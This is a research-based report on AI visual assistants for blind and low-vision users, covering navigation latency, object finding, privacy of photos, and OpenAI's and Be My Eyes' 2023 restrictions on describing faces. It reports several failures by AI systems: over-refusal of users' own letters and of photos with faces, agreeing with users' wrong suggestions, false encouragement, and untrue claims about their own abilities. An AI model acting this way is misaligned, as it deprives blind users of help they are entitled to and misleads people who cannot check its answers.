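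Another participant heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" Be My AI then gave the right price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that it may have simply agreed with him without looking at the photo again. A better check would be to take a new photo and ask for the price without suggesting one, since a model that tends to agree would also confirm a wrong guess.

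### Refusing to read a user's own letters

Nearly half of VisionPal's abstentions concerned text, mostly because GPT-4o treated the content as sensitive. It did so inconsistently. One participant got a complete transcription of a letter about his salary, while another asked for similar details from his post and got a refusal. The app also read out medical labels with participants' full names on them. It was just as erratic about people's appearance. One man got around a refusal by accident when he misspelled his request as "Discord a man there". (The next section but one deals with refusals to describe faces.)

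When the model refuses to read a letter, the user still needs to know what it says and may have to show it to a neighbour or a volunteer, which makes it less private. The refusal doesn't keep the letter from the company either, because the photo is already on its server. One reason to refuse is that the model can't determine whether the letter belongs to the person holding the phone, but a sighted person can read someone else's letter without asking an app.

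The app declined to read some text that it could have read, yet confidently made up answers about text that was illegible. Declining when text was illegible, rather than when it was sensitive, would have served participants much better.

### Private things in the picture

Of the 551 diary entries, 91 (16.5 percent) contained something sensitive, such as medical or financial information, personal details or a face. The Maryland researchers published most of the interactions as a dataset, but left out ten at participants' request and redacted 43 images or pieces of text.

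Blind people consider many things private besides bank statements and addresses. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) lists prescriptions, pregnancy tests, unflattering photos and untidy rooms among those identified by earlier research. As the title suggests, people may turn to AI because they don't want someone they know to see such things. Sending a picture to a company can seem more private than showing it to a relative, who might mention it later, but the company may keep the picture for much longer.

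Users can choose whether to photograph a prescription, but they can't always tell what else is in the frame, such as a letter lying next to a cereal box. The apps advise people not to photograph personal information, but blind users sometimes can't avoid it, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025). Software that detects nudity, documents or bystanders in photos already exists for sighted people. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) notes that developers haven't adapted it for people who can't see the result. It also notes that some blind people hesitate to ask sighted helpers because they fear exposing something private.

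One solution is to hide private information automatically. The simplest method covers the whole document, but then a user can't get the customer service number from her bank statement. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) describes FiG-Priv, a system that hides only high-risk details, such as the account number. The researchers tested it on photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of 16 kinds of private object, and measured how much better models answered questions when more of the document stayed visible.

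Masking keeps information from the company only if it happens on the phone, before the app uploads the photo. If the software misses an account number, a blind user can't easily tell that it's still visible. A detail can also be both private and necessary, such as the dose on a prescription she is asking about. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose a spoken warning, which would at least let her decide whether to send the picture.

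### When contractors see the footage

Company staff and contractors may also look at the pictures. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had been labelling footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to train Meta's AI. The workers told the journalists they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They had also seen bank cards, according to The Decoder.

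Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, which also mentions investigations by British and Kenyan regulators. A lawsuit filed in California in March accuses Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to contractors. Fortune's *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta disputes the allegations. By September, more than 70 people who had used the glasses were suing the company, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

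Wearers have limited control over their footage. They can manage or delete photos, videos and voice interactions, according to Meta's website, which Hong cites, but The Decoder reports they can't turn off the processing. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says none of the glasses' AI features work without sending footage or audio to Meta's servers.

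This matters more for blind wearers than for most others. A blind person may need the AI to read her bank card, which a sighted person can do without the glasses. She may also not know when she is standing in front of a mirror.

Blind people can also benefit when companies train on their photos, since models have probably seen too few blurred and badly framed pictures. Be My Eyes has announced that it is helping Meta train AI models to make them more accessible. If its users' photos resemble those in the Cornell diaries, about one in six will contain something sensitive. In Maryland, a researcher asked each of the 11 participants, interaction by interaction, what the team could publish. That would be much harder for Be My Eyes, which has more than a million blind and low-vision users.

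## Walking and reaching: tests of live camera assistance

VisionPal and Be My AI answer questions about one photo at a time, and a tin or a letter stays still while the user waits. With live video, she can talk to the assistant while she walks down a street or reaches for a cup. An answer can then be right about the picture but still mislead her, because she has moved since the camera took it. She also needs to know an object's direction and distance, which a label doesn't tell her. If the assistant is silent, she may think the way is clear.

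### How far she walks before the answer comes

A blind user walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 2.6 metres during a two-second delay. If the picture showed a pole two metres ahead, she has already passed it or walked into it by the time she hears the description.

In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed how long Be My AI and two live video assistants, Doubao and VIA-Agent, took to start speaking after a user finished asking a question. Doubao is a Chinese chatbot, and VIA-Agent is the researchers' own prototype. The distances below are these times multiplied by the speed of 1.3 metres per second.

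| Assistant | Median delay | Distance walked | Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of answers | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 2.3 s | 3.0 m | 7.6 s | 9.9 m |
| VIA-Agent | 2.8 s | 3.6 m | 7.9 s | 10.3 m |
| Be My AI | 7.4 s | 9.6 m | 13.9 s | 18.1 m |

Listening to the answer also takes time. VIA-Agent's replies averaged 28.5 words on a cluttered indoor route, which is about 11 seconds of ordinary speech. A person walks another 14 metres in that time. A walker can stop to listen, but an oncoming cyclist may not stop. If the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second and the walker keeps going, the gap between them shrinks by 12.6 metres in two seconds.

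Software that runs on the phone itself and recognises only a short list of objects can be much faster. NavSight, an app for people with low vision, highlights kerbs, cars and other outdoor objects on the phone's screen. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that it takes 70 milliseconds per frame. Its user walks nine centimetres in that time.

### Asking ChatGPT to keep watch

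OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested it with six blind people and two with low vision. The tasks included telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room, locating a lift and getting to a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers went along and stepped in when needed for safety.

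ChatGPT did well when users pointed the camera at stationary objects. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it told one man to tilt a wrapper away from the light to reduce glare. With a still photo, he would have had to take another picture and hope it had less glare.

ChatGPT did badly when participants asked it to watch for something. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. All eight participants tried and failed to get a running description, because ChatGPT spoke only when someone had just spoken to it. Yet when one participant raised this problem, it replied that it could describe what it saw as he moved the camera. One woman had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before ChatGPT found it.

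With a spice bottle, this wastes a few seconds. But another participant had asked for warnings about obstacles, and someone who then hears none has good reason to think the way is clear. Zhao, Wang and colleagues interviewed a man who had told an AI assistant to alert him when it recognised a door. He pointed the camera at the door for a long time and heard nothing. A regular tick or vibration would at least show that the software was still running, though not that it would recognise a hazard.

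ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It described a staircase behind one woman when there was none. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, and when she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. It told a woman to turn round when she already had. It kept encouraging people with phrases like "You're almost there!", even when it had sent them the wrong way. One participant worried about hearing that just before stepping off an edge.

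The assistant also agreed with wrong suggestions. It correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and insisted that the label read peppermint citrus. A walker who asks "The path is clear, isn't it?" may therefore get a yes whether or not the path is clear.

Some participants still got useful help by combining ChatGPT's descriptions with their other senses. A woman with some sight couldn't make out a building's glass doors, so ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area. She walked toward it, listening for people coming in, and reached the entrance. Chang and colleagues didn't count how often answers were right, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors can occur than of how common they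 are now.

### Assistants that assume the user can see

Before building VIA-Agent, Zhao, Wang and colleagues interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people. Thirteen had trouble with the last few metres of a journey, when a navigation app announces that they have arrived but there may be 20 shops to choose from. Ten stressed that delays could cause failure or injury when things around them were moving. One wanted obstacle warnings precise to half a second, and all three assistants in the table were far slower than that. Unreliable answers frustrated all seven who had used AI assistants.

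The researchers think many of these problems come from sighted-default bias, their term for assistants answering as if the user could also see the scene. That would explain both the long descriptions and the failure to say when they are unsure. In Chang's study, for example, a blind woman asked ChatGPT about the ingredients of two seasonings, and it asked whether she could read them off the label.

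VIA-Agent uses a Doubao model with different instructions. It must keep its replies short and restate the user's goal to itself before each one, so that it doesn't start describing the room instead. It also states, hedges or omits each claim depending on how confident it is. Nine people with visual impairments tried VIA-Agent, Doubao and Be My AI, each walking six routes and fetching three objects with every assistant.

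| | VIA-Agent | Doubao | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed within four minutes | 87% | 76% | 0% |
| Objects fetched within three minutes | 93% | 89% | 48% |
| Directions that were correct | 80% | 65% | 29% |
| Objects correctly identified | 94% | 89% | 31% |

Be My AI's score of zero was mostly due to the time limit, since its users had to stop, take a photo and wait at every stage. VIA-Agent's lead over Doubao in completed tasks could be due to chance, but VIA-Agent was faster, averaging 92 seconds per task to Doubao's 117.

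Even VIA-Agent got one direction in five wrong. If a route needs five directions and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about a third of the time. Participants still completed 87 percent of the routes, so they must often have recovered from a bad direction, perhaps by asking again or using their own skills. Recovering is easier in a corridor than at the edge of a road. On the hardest routes, which were crowded and partly outdoors, only five of the nine arrived in time.

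### Guiding a hand to a cup

Reaching for an object is a safer test of directions than walking. *Assisting the Blind to Reach Daily Objects Using Smart Glasses* (Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2026) describes glasses that search for whatever the wearer names. As the wearer turns their head, stereo tones indicate whether the object is to the left or right, and higher or lower. In a pilot test, people had to grab a red bottle or reach an empty chair among distracting objects. They took 53 seconds on average with these glasses and 126 seconds with Ray-Ban Meta glasses running Meta's built-in AI.

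But there were only five participants, and they were blindfolded rather than blind. One blind person also used the glasses successfully to shop for groceries. Blindfolded people lack the skills blind people have developed, which can distort a comparison in either direction. Blindfolded participants did better than people with low vision in the smartwatch test of face recognition, but worse with another pair of glasses, which play a distinct sound for each object in view. Zhu, Hossain and colleagues (2023) tested these glasses on 14 people, half of them blind or with low vision, in *An investigation into the effectiveness of using acoustic touch to assist people*. According to Physics World, the blind and low-vision participants did about as well with the glasses as when loudspeakers beside the objects played the sounds, while the blindfolded participants did worse with the glasses than with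 the loudspeakers.

Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *NaviSense*. They had 12 blind and low-vision people fetch a milk carton, party cups and a box of pasta from a shelf holding eight items. NaviSense is a phone app that guides users by voice and by vibrations that get faster as they get closer to the object.

| | NaviSense | Ray-Ban Meta | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
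| Time to locate the object | 16 s | 21 s | 48 s |
| Time to reach it and pick it up | 16 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| Successful attempts | 95% | 56% | 86% |
| Wrong objects touched (average) | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Total time was 22 percent lower with NaviSense than with the Meta glasses, a smaller gap than the 58 percent in the blindfolded test. Guidance barely shortened the reach itself. It mainly helped people touch far fewer wrong objects and usually end up with the right one.

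NaviSense also handles delay well. The phone sends a picture to a server, where a vision-language model finds the requested object. The phone then uses its depth sensor to convert the object's position in the picture into a point in the room, and tracks that point as the user moves. It can therefore guide the user's hand without waiting for the server before each correction. This works for a cup on a shelf, but less well for anything that moves after the software has found it.

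Measured positions also seem more dependable than directions worked out by a language model. ObjectFinder, a pair of glasses with a depth camera, gives positions such as "11 o'clock, 2.4 meters away". It can also have a language model plan a route to the object, but only 79.8 percent of the directions in these routes were right (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ObjectFinder*), almost the same as VIA-Agent's figure.

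*Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. Thirteen blind and low-vision people tried to find a person in a room while wearing NOA, a camera vest made by the Swiss company Biped, with which at least one author is affiliated. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts when the vest gave a position and then directional sounds, and in 62 percent when generative AI described where the person was. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but all 13 participants preferred the sounds.

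Audio guidance can also get in the way, because blind people listen for traffic, footsteps and echoes. Fourteen of the 15 people interviewed for *Sighted by Default* wanted audio that left their ears open. For this reason, *AIDEN* (Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues, 2025) guides users to objects by vibration and uses speech only for reading text and answering questions.

### A bottle marked as a pole

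Wu and colleagues gave NavSight to 12 people with low vision, aged 25 to 88, for about a week of ordinary walks. The app recognises 21 kinds of outdoor object and draws coloured outlines or patches over them on the phone's screen. One woman found that the app had marked a drink bottle on the ground as a pole but had not marked a nearby bench. Mislabelling the bottle did little harm, since she would want to avoid it anyway, but somebody could walk into the bench.

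Before the trial, the researchers had tested the app's recogniser on street photos. It made these errors:

| Object | Share it missed | Share of its markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 17% | 16% |
| Pedestrians | 25% | 24% |
| Benches | 68% | 46% |
| Sewer drains | 70% | 40% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 79% | 28% |

With miss rates like these, a user can conclude very little from an unmarked path. If there is a one in ten chance that a bench stands on the next stretch of pavement, the chance is still 7 percent after the app marks nothing (ignoring false alarms). For a car with the same starting odds, it falls to about 2 percent. A moving camera gives the app more than one chance to spot the bench, but successive frames look much alike, so the app may well miss it again. Stairs, potholes and overhanging branches aren't among the 21 kinds of object, so the lack of a marking is no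 evidence that the path is free of them.

Two participants reported that the app sometimes coloured a step as part of the pavement, which was worse than a missing outline because it hid the change in height. Puddles and patches of sunlight under trees also made it mark the wrong surface as pavement. The app was therefore least reliable in wet weather, when people with low vision most needed it because rain makes kerbs harder to see.

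All 12 noticed errors by comparing the screen with what they could see, which a totally blind person can't do. Eight said the screen distracted them from their surroundings. One man never used the app while walking. He stopped at junctions and obstacles to check the screen, then put the phone away before moving on. But one woman said the app alerted her to a car turning into a driveway right in front of her, which she would not otherwise have seen.

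### When a warning is worth giving

The confidence threshold for naming a tin should be high if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, but the threshold for warnings should usually be low. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real hazard, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *p* the chance that the hazard is real. A warning is worth giving when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If falling down stairs is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the app should warn the user even when it is only 2 percent sure the stairs are there.

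The costs differ between hazards:

| Hazard | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Would a cane find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs going down | A serious fall | She stops and feels for the edge | Yes, usually one step ahead |
| Kerb | A trip, or walking into the road unawares | She stops on level ground and may lose her line | Yes |
| Vehicle | Possibly death | She waits longer than necessary, or stops halfway across | Not in time, so she relies on hearing |
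| Overhead branch | A blow to the face or head | She slows down or ducks | No |

False alarms for stairs and kerbs do little harm because a cane user can check for the hazard within a second or so. A false vehicle warning delays her by a few seconds on the pavement, but in the middle of the road it may make her stop in front of traffic. A 2 percent threshold can also produce dozens of false alarms for each real hazard, and people who hear that many stop paying attention. *F* therefore grows with every false alarm, and a threshold that makes sense for one warning may be too low for a whole walk.

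### What canes and guide dogs do better

*Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility* (2026) describes the standard cane technique, which dates from 1944. The user sweeps the tip to the right as her left foot moves forward, testing the ground where her right foot will land. The cane finds steps, kerbs and holes by touch and transmits the texture of the ground. It has no battery or server delay, and it works in bad light. If the tip meets nothing where the ground should be, the user feels the drop at once, whereas a camera system that fails to recognise the same drop gives no warning.

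*Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles* reports a test of the EyeCane, a handheld electronic sensor, used without a white cane. Users avoided large and high obstacles efficiently, but the device detected steps, kerbs and holes inconsistently. The researchers concluded that it would be more useful attached to a white cane.

A cane misses obstacles above the waist or beyond its tip. In an obstacle test described in *The Flexible Action System*, people walking without sight hit 52 percent of obstacles at head height and 23 percent of those at ground level. Manduchi and Kurniawan surveyed more than 300 blind and legally blind people about such accidents in *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*. Pittet and colleagues report that, in a survey of that size, 13 percent of people hurt their heads and 7 percent fell at least once a month. *Wearable Travel Aids for Blind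 and Partially Sighted People* gives figures of 15 percent for monthly head-height collisions and about 40 percent for yearly ones.

A guide dog steers its handler round obstacles and stops at kerbs and steps. Trainers also teach it to refuse a command that would take the handler in front of a car, which no assistant described here can do reliably. But a dog can't read a shop sign or show its handler which door is the entrance. BAWA, citing Manduchi and Kurniawan, reports that guide dogs don't seem to prevent head injuries and falls better than proper use of a long cane.

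A camera can detect some obstacles that a cane misses. Pittet and colleagues had their 13 participants walk a 28-metre corridor with cardboard boxes on the floor and foam rolls at waist and head height. With a cane alone, participants bumped into obstacles with their bodies 2.9 times on average. With the cane and NOA, which warns of obstacles through sounds that indicate direction, height and distance, the average was 1.6. The BuzzClip, an ultrasonic clip that vibrates, didn't help.

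People walked more slowly with NOA, at 60 percent of their preferred speed instead of 68, although they had received only about 45 minutes of guided training. Some said warnings came too late or not at all. Foam rolls in a quiet corridor are much easier to deal with than branches on a windy street. Still, this is the best evidence here that a camera used with a cane can make walking safer.

### What makers advise, and injuries so far

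Most makers of general assistants tell people not to rely on them for walking. Google gives this warning for Guided vision. OpenAI's app showed a warning when users switched on live video, telling them not to use it for navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. Chang and colleagues found that the message disappeared quickly and that screen readers couldn't read it, so blind users could easily miss it. VIA-Agent describes a real-time assistant but says this doesn't mean it can avoid obstacles within a fraction of a second. Biped, by contrast, sells NOA specifically for avoiding obstacles.

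Many users are cautious about these tools. One blind man in Chang's study said they are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills". The six NavSight participants who carried canes all kept using them.

None of these studies reports an injury. Two NavSight participants had near misses, one with a bicycle and one with people on a cycle path. Neither had set the app to highlight what she nearly collided with, and both added it afterwards. Wu and colleagues state that nobody reported a fall or injury while using the app.

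The absence of falls is weak evidence that NavSight is safe. The 12 participants used it for a total of roughly 31 hours. If 7 percent of them would normally fall once a month, one would expect about 0.2 falls among them in a week, with or without the app. Even if NavSight had doubled their risk, the most likely number of falls would still have been zero.

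## Faces withheld: OpenAI, Be My Eyes and the dispute over describing people

In 2023, blind testers of Be My AI stopped hearing about people's faces because OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model produced the app's descriptions, had decided to withhold that information. This differs from a recognition error, such as an app failing to mark a bench.

### What the testers had and lost

Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster who runs an employment agency in Wellington, New Zealand, was one of the app's early testers. He photographed the dispensers in a hotel bathroom and learned which held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel. On social media he found a photo whose caption mentioned only a happy woman with blond hair. The app added that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan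 Herald, the app later stopped describing faces to him, with privacy as the stated reason. Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

When the report came out in July 2023, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal explained the company's concerns. The model could recognise public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his employees. It might also give someone the wrong name, for example by mistaking one famous technology boss for another. OpenAI didn't want it to comment on people's gender or emotional state either. Biometric Update reported that the company also feared legal trouble in places that require consent for using biometric data. These concerns were mostly about naming people or drawing conclusions about them, but testers also lost plain descriptions of faces.

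In the comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), blind users of Apple devices tracked the restriction as it came and went. On 7 September, one man asked for more detail about a beach photo of his wife in a bikini, and the app responded with a message about preserving her privacy. He wrote that his wife, who was listening, laughed and asked why she would have posed for the photo if she wanted privacy. The next day, another user reported that the app was describing faces again.

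By 15 September it was rejecting whole photos, with a message that it had detected a face or a person. One woman couldn't get a description of a funnel cake, apparently because she was holding it in the picture. Some photos of people still got through, and users tried switching off wi-fi and location services to find out why, with no consistent result. David Redmond and two colleagues at the charity Vision Ireland had the same problem.

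On 18 September 2023, Be My Eyes published a statement titled *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*. The company acknowledged legitimate privacy concerns but shared its users' frustration. It stressed that it wanted only "basic facial and human descriptions", because identifying people raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve.

The next morning Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and soon after, the app began describing faces again. Redmond and his colleagues were about to go live with a podcast on the problem. When he asked the chief executive what had happened, the chief executive said only that the feature was currently working.

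### What OpenAI promised

On 25 September 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, which describes the risks and safeguards of the image-reading version of GPT-4. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people had tested Be My AI from March to early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, or about three per person every two days.

Testers had repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI promised to let Be My AI describe faces "without identifying people by name". It hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do", and left open whether blind people should get special consideration in the rules on faces.

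OpenAI had trained the model in general to refuse requests to identify somebody, to say whether two photos showed the same person, or to state sensitive traits such as age or race. The model was also supposed to refuse to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, conclusions that the image cannot support, such as what job a woman does or which of two people is more dangerous.

In internal tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify celebrities, politicians and OpenAI employees in photos, and it never gave a correct name. It also refused every request for ungrounded inferences.

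These figures measure how reliably the model refused when OpenAI wanted it to. An app that rejected every photo with a person in it would also score 100 percent, and the one testers had in mid-September came close to doing so. To show what blind users lost because of the safeguards, OpenAI would also have had to measure how often the model refused harmless questions, such as whether anyone in a family photo was smiling. OpenAI didn't publish that figure in the card.

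OpenAI also measured the style of the refusals and counted only short ones as correct, giving "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as an example. A sighted user who gets this reply can look at the photo and guess the reason, but a blind user may wonder whether the picture was too dark, whether she cut off the person's head, or whether the company forbids the answer. If she doesn't know the refusal is company policy, she may keep taking new photos.

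### Describing, inferring and naming

People on both sides often talked about "faces" as if an app could do only one thing with them. It can do at least three:

| What the app does | Example | What it relies on besides the picture | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes visible features | She has short grey hair and is smiling | Very little | It gets her hair colour wrong |
| Infers a trait or feeling | She is about 60 and happy | Assumptions about how age and happiness look | She is 48, and smiling out of politeness |
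| Names the person | She is Maria | Saved photos, or faces learned in training | She is Maria's sister |

In practice, it is hard to describe people without inferring things about them. In one description posted on AppleVis during the dispute, Be My AI reported a "young boy" with a cheerful expression. The description is useful, but "young", "boy" and "cheerful" are all inferences. An app that avoided inference would have to report details such as the person's height and the shape of their mouth. Be My AI went much further when Redmond jokingly asked whether David, the young man in a photo, was a fine specimen of a man. It agreed that he was well presented and had a pleasant demeanour.

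A description can also be enough to identify someone. One AppleVis commenter had lost his sight fairly recently and still remembered what his relatives looked like. When Be My AI described a photo of a family gathering the day before his wedding, he could work out who everybody was. Someone blind from birth would have needed names. The app also once gave Redmond a person's name without being asked.

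A year earlier, in June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service, which other companies build into their software, would stop estimating emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost these functions at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft pointed out that experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling varies between situations, regions and groups of people. It also feared that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

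But Microsoft kept the same functions for Seeing AI, because it considered them valuable in controlled settings for people with disabilities. Treating the app differently makes sense because the danger of misuse is lower when a blind woman asks whether her friend is smiling than when a lender is deciding whether to give him a loan. Both products have the same accuracy problem, however. If a smile is poor evidence of happiness, it is still poor evidence when Seeing AI reports it, and a blind user can't look at the face and judge for herself. Reporting "smiling" instead of "happy" would avoid much of this problem.

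Like OpenAI, Microsoft removed more than its reasons required. A beard is visible, and no theory of emotion is needed to report it.

### The equal-access argument

Mosen, Be My Eyes and many of the AppleVis commenters objected to the restriction on much the same grounds:

1. Sighted people get this information just by looking.
2. A blind person who asks an app for it wants only what sighted people already have.
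3. Refusing her therefore puts her at a disadvantage.

They concluded that the app should answer. How well the argument works depends on whether the user wants a description, an inference or a name.

**What sighted people get by looking.** Sighted people can see hair, glasses and smiles, so the claim is true for visible features. They also guess at age and mood, sometimes wrongly, but they can revise a guess because they see the face themselves. A blind user who hears that a man looks angry doesn't know whether he was frowning at her or squinting into the sun. In a conversation she can compare the description with his voice, but she can't do that with a photo.

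With names, the claim holds only for people the viewer already knows. At the party imagined earlier, with 100 strangers and five friends, a sighted guest could name the five friends and perhaps a celebrity. Software can also identify strangers. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) warned that someone could take a photo of a person in a courthouse, upload it to the face search engine PimEyes, and find out who the person was and what was online about them. People can't easily protect themselves from this, because a face is a marker they "cannot change or hide", according to the digital rights group EFF.

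Equal access is therefore a good argument for naming friends, which participants in Facebook's 2018 trial wanted most, and for naming famous people in news photos, but not for naming strangers. It also supports telling a user whether two photos show the same person, which OpenAI's rules excluded. A sighted commuter may notice that the man at the bus stop was also there yesterday, without knowing his name. However, the same function would help someone follow a stranger from photo to photo.

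A blind user may get the same information as a sighted person, but the person in front of her is in a different position, because a glance leaves no record. Be My AI sends the photo to OpenAI, and Be My Eyes keeps the chat for 30 days unless the user saves it for longer, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. This is a reasonable objection to photographing people but a weaker one to describing them, because the photo had already reached OpenAI when the app refused to describe it, as with the letters that VisionPal refused to read.

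Blind people also differ in how much they want to hear about appearance. Only five of the eight people interviewed before the Facebook trial wanted it described. In July 2026 the American Council of the Blind, a membership organisation, considered a resolution against speakers who describe their own hair and clothes at length without being asked. Its drafters wanted standards that put slides, charts and handouts first, and complained that listeners had to spend effort filtering out personal details. The resolution failed, according to the council's *2026 Resolutions* (2026).

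That vote doesn't show whether members support or oppose AI face descriptions. The resolution was about human speakers in workplaces and classrooms, and the organisation's summary doesn't give members' reasons for rejecting it. An audience also has to listen to whatever a speaker chooses to describe, whereas an app's user can decide whether to ask about a face, so equal access requires only that a description be available when the user wants one.

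The AppleVis comments leave little doubt that refusals to describe people put some users at a disadvantage. One newly married man came home to find that the app was blocking his wedding photos, and he felt excluded from conversations about them. He could have asked his sighted wife, but for him that was "not the same thing". When the descriptions came back, he finally learned what was in a photo captioned "Wow!" and understood a joke someone had posted as a picture.

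A woman who had been exchanging selfies with her boyfriend, who is also blind, wrote that the restriction felt as if someone had gouged out her eyes in her sleep. People who are upset are more likely to post, so the comments can't show how many testers felt this way. One new user didn't care much about faces for now. Another commenter thought that the app had never described faces fully and that the restriction had nothing to do with anyone's rights.

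A refusal could also leave the person in the photo with less privacy, if the user then showed it to a sighted volunteer.

A wrong answer can still be worse than a refusal. An app that calls brown hair black does little harm, but if it wrongly reports that a colleague looked annoyed in the team photo, the user may treat him differently for weeks, and he won't know why. The case against refusing is therefore strongest for visible features such as hair color, where errors usually matter least.

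The argument doesn't address whether the interests of the person in the picture outweigh the user's. If they do, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three claims are true. Redmond compared the question to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where society decided long ago that the passenger's right to bring her dog comes before the driver's objection to having an animal in the car. He thought society had not yet decided whether a blind person's right to an accurate description comes before the objections of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces.

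The comparison works fairly well for descriptions, which tell the user only what everyone nearby can already see, but badly for naming strangers. The taxi driver can see the dog, and the inconvenience ends with the ride. A woman on a train may not realise that someone has photographed her, and a stranger who learns her name can look her up after the journey.

In practice, a general chatbot also has no good way of knowing whether the person asking is blind. OpenAI and Microsoft both made their exceptions for an app instead of for a group of people. This is a weak barrier, because Be My AI and Seeing AI are free and sighted people can install them too. But photographing thousands of job applicants one by one with Seeing AI to sort them by apparent mood would be much slower than sending the pictures to an automated service.

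### What the apps will say in late 2026

According to Be My Eyes, Be My AI describes faces but doesn't name people or give detailed information about them. In Illinois, it doesn't describe faces at all.

The reason is Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which Be My Eyes presents as a ban on identifying faces by biometric scanning. But ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* explains that companies may collect biometric data if they meet certain conditions, including informing the person in writing. Doing this for everyone who appears in a photo is hardly practical.

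Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal in Illinois because they don't identify anybody, but it doesn't want to take the risk. Its caution is understandable. Lower courts disagreed in 2024 about whether the state's biometric privacy law covered face scans that can't identify a person, according to *Getting BIPA Right*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the same law (Yew and Xiang, 2022, *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*).

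Seeing AI goes further by naming people the user has saved, and its 2026 store listing, copied by AppFollow, still offers estimates of age, gender and expression. Google Photos also relies on its users for names. They can label faces in their collection with a name and a relationship such as "Mom" or "Friend", according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. The app's Gemini features use those labels to answer questions and may guess people's ages, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*. In both products, users get names only for people they or a helper have already labelled, which is close to what a sighted person could do with the same pictures.

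General chatbots vary more. In July 2025 Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), asked six models to name any notable people in several photos. These are the six models' results for three of the photos:

| Model | Barack Obama | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg | Woolf himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene without a name | Declined to name them | Described him without a name |
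| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Found nobody notable |
| Llama 4 Scout | Correct | Correct names in the wrong order | Found nobody notable |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Took Chan for Sheryl Sandberg | Replied that it can't identify people |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Correct | Correct | Found nobody notable |

The table covers too few photos to give error rates, but it shows how these models fail. Sandberg, a former Meta executive, doesn't look like Chan, but she appears in many photos with Zuckerberg. Mistral's model may have guessed her name for that reason, much as other models mistook Sprite for Pepsi. Llama's mistake would lead a blind listener to attach each name to the wrong person. Mistral's reply about Woolf was untrue, since the model had just identified Obama. A user who believed it would wrongly conclude that the app never names anyone.

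None of the models named Woolf, although the photo comes up in searches for his name. So a chatbot that recognises presidents is still unlikely to tell a blind user which of her friends has sat down opposite her. She needs a gallery of saved faces for that, which makes Seeing AI more useful for this task than a much more powerful general model.

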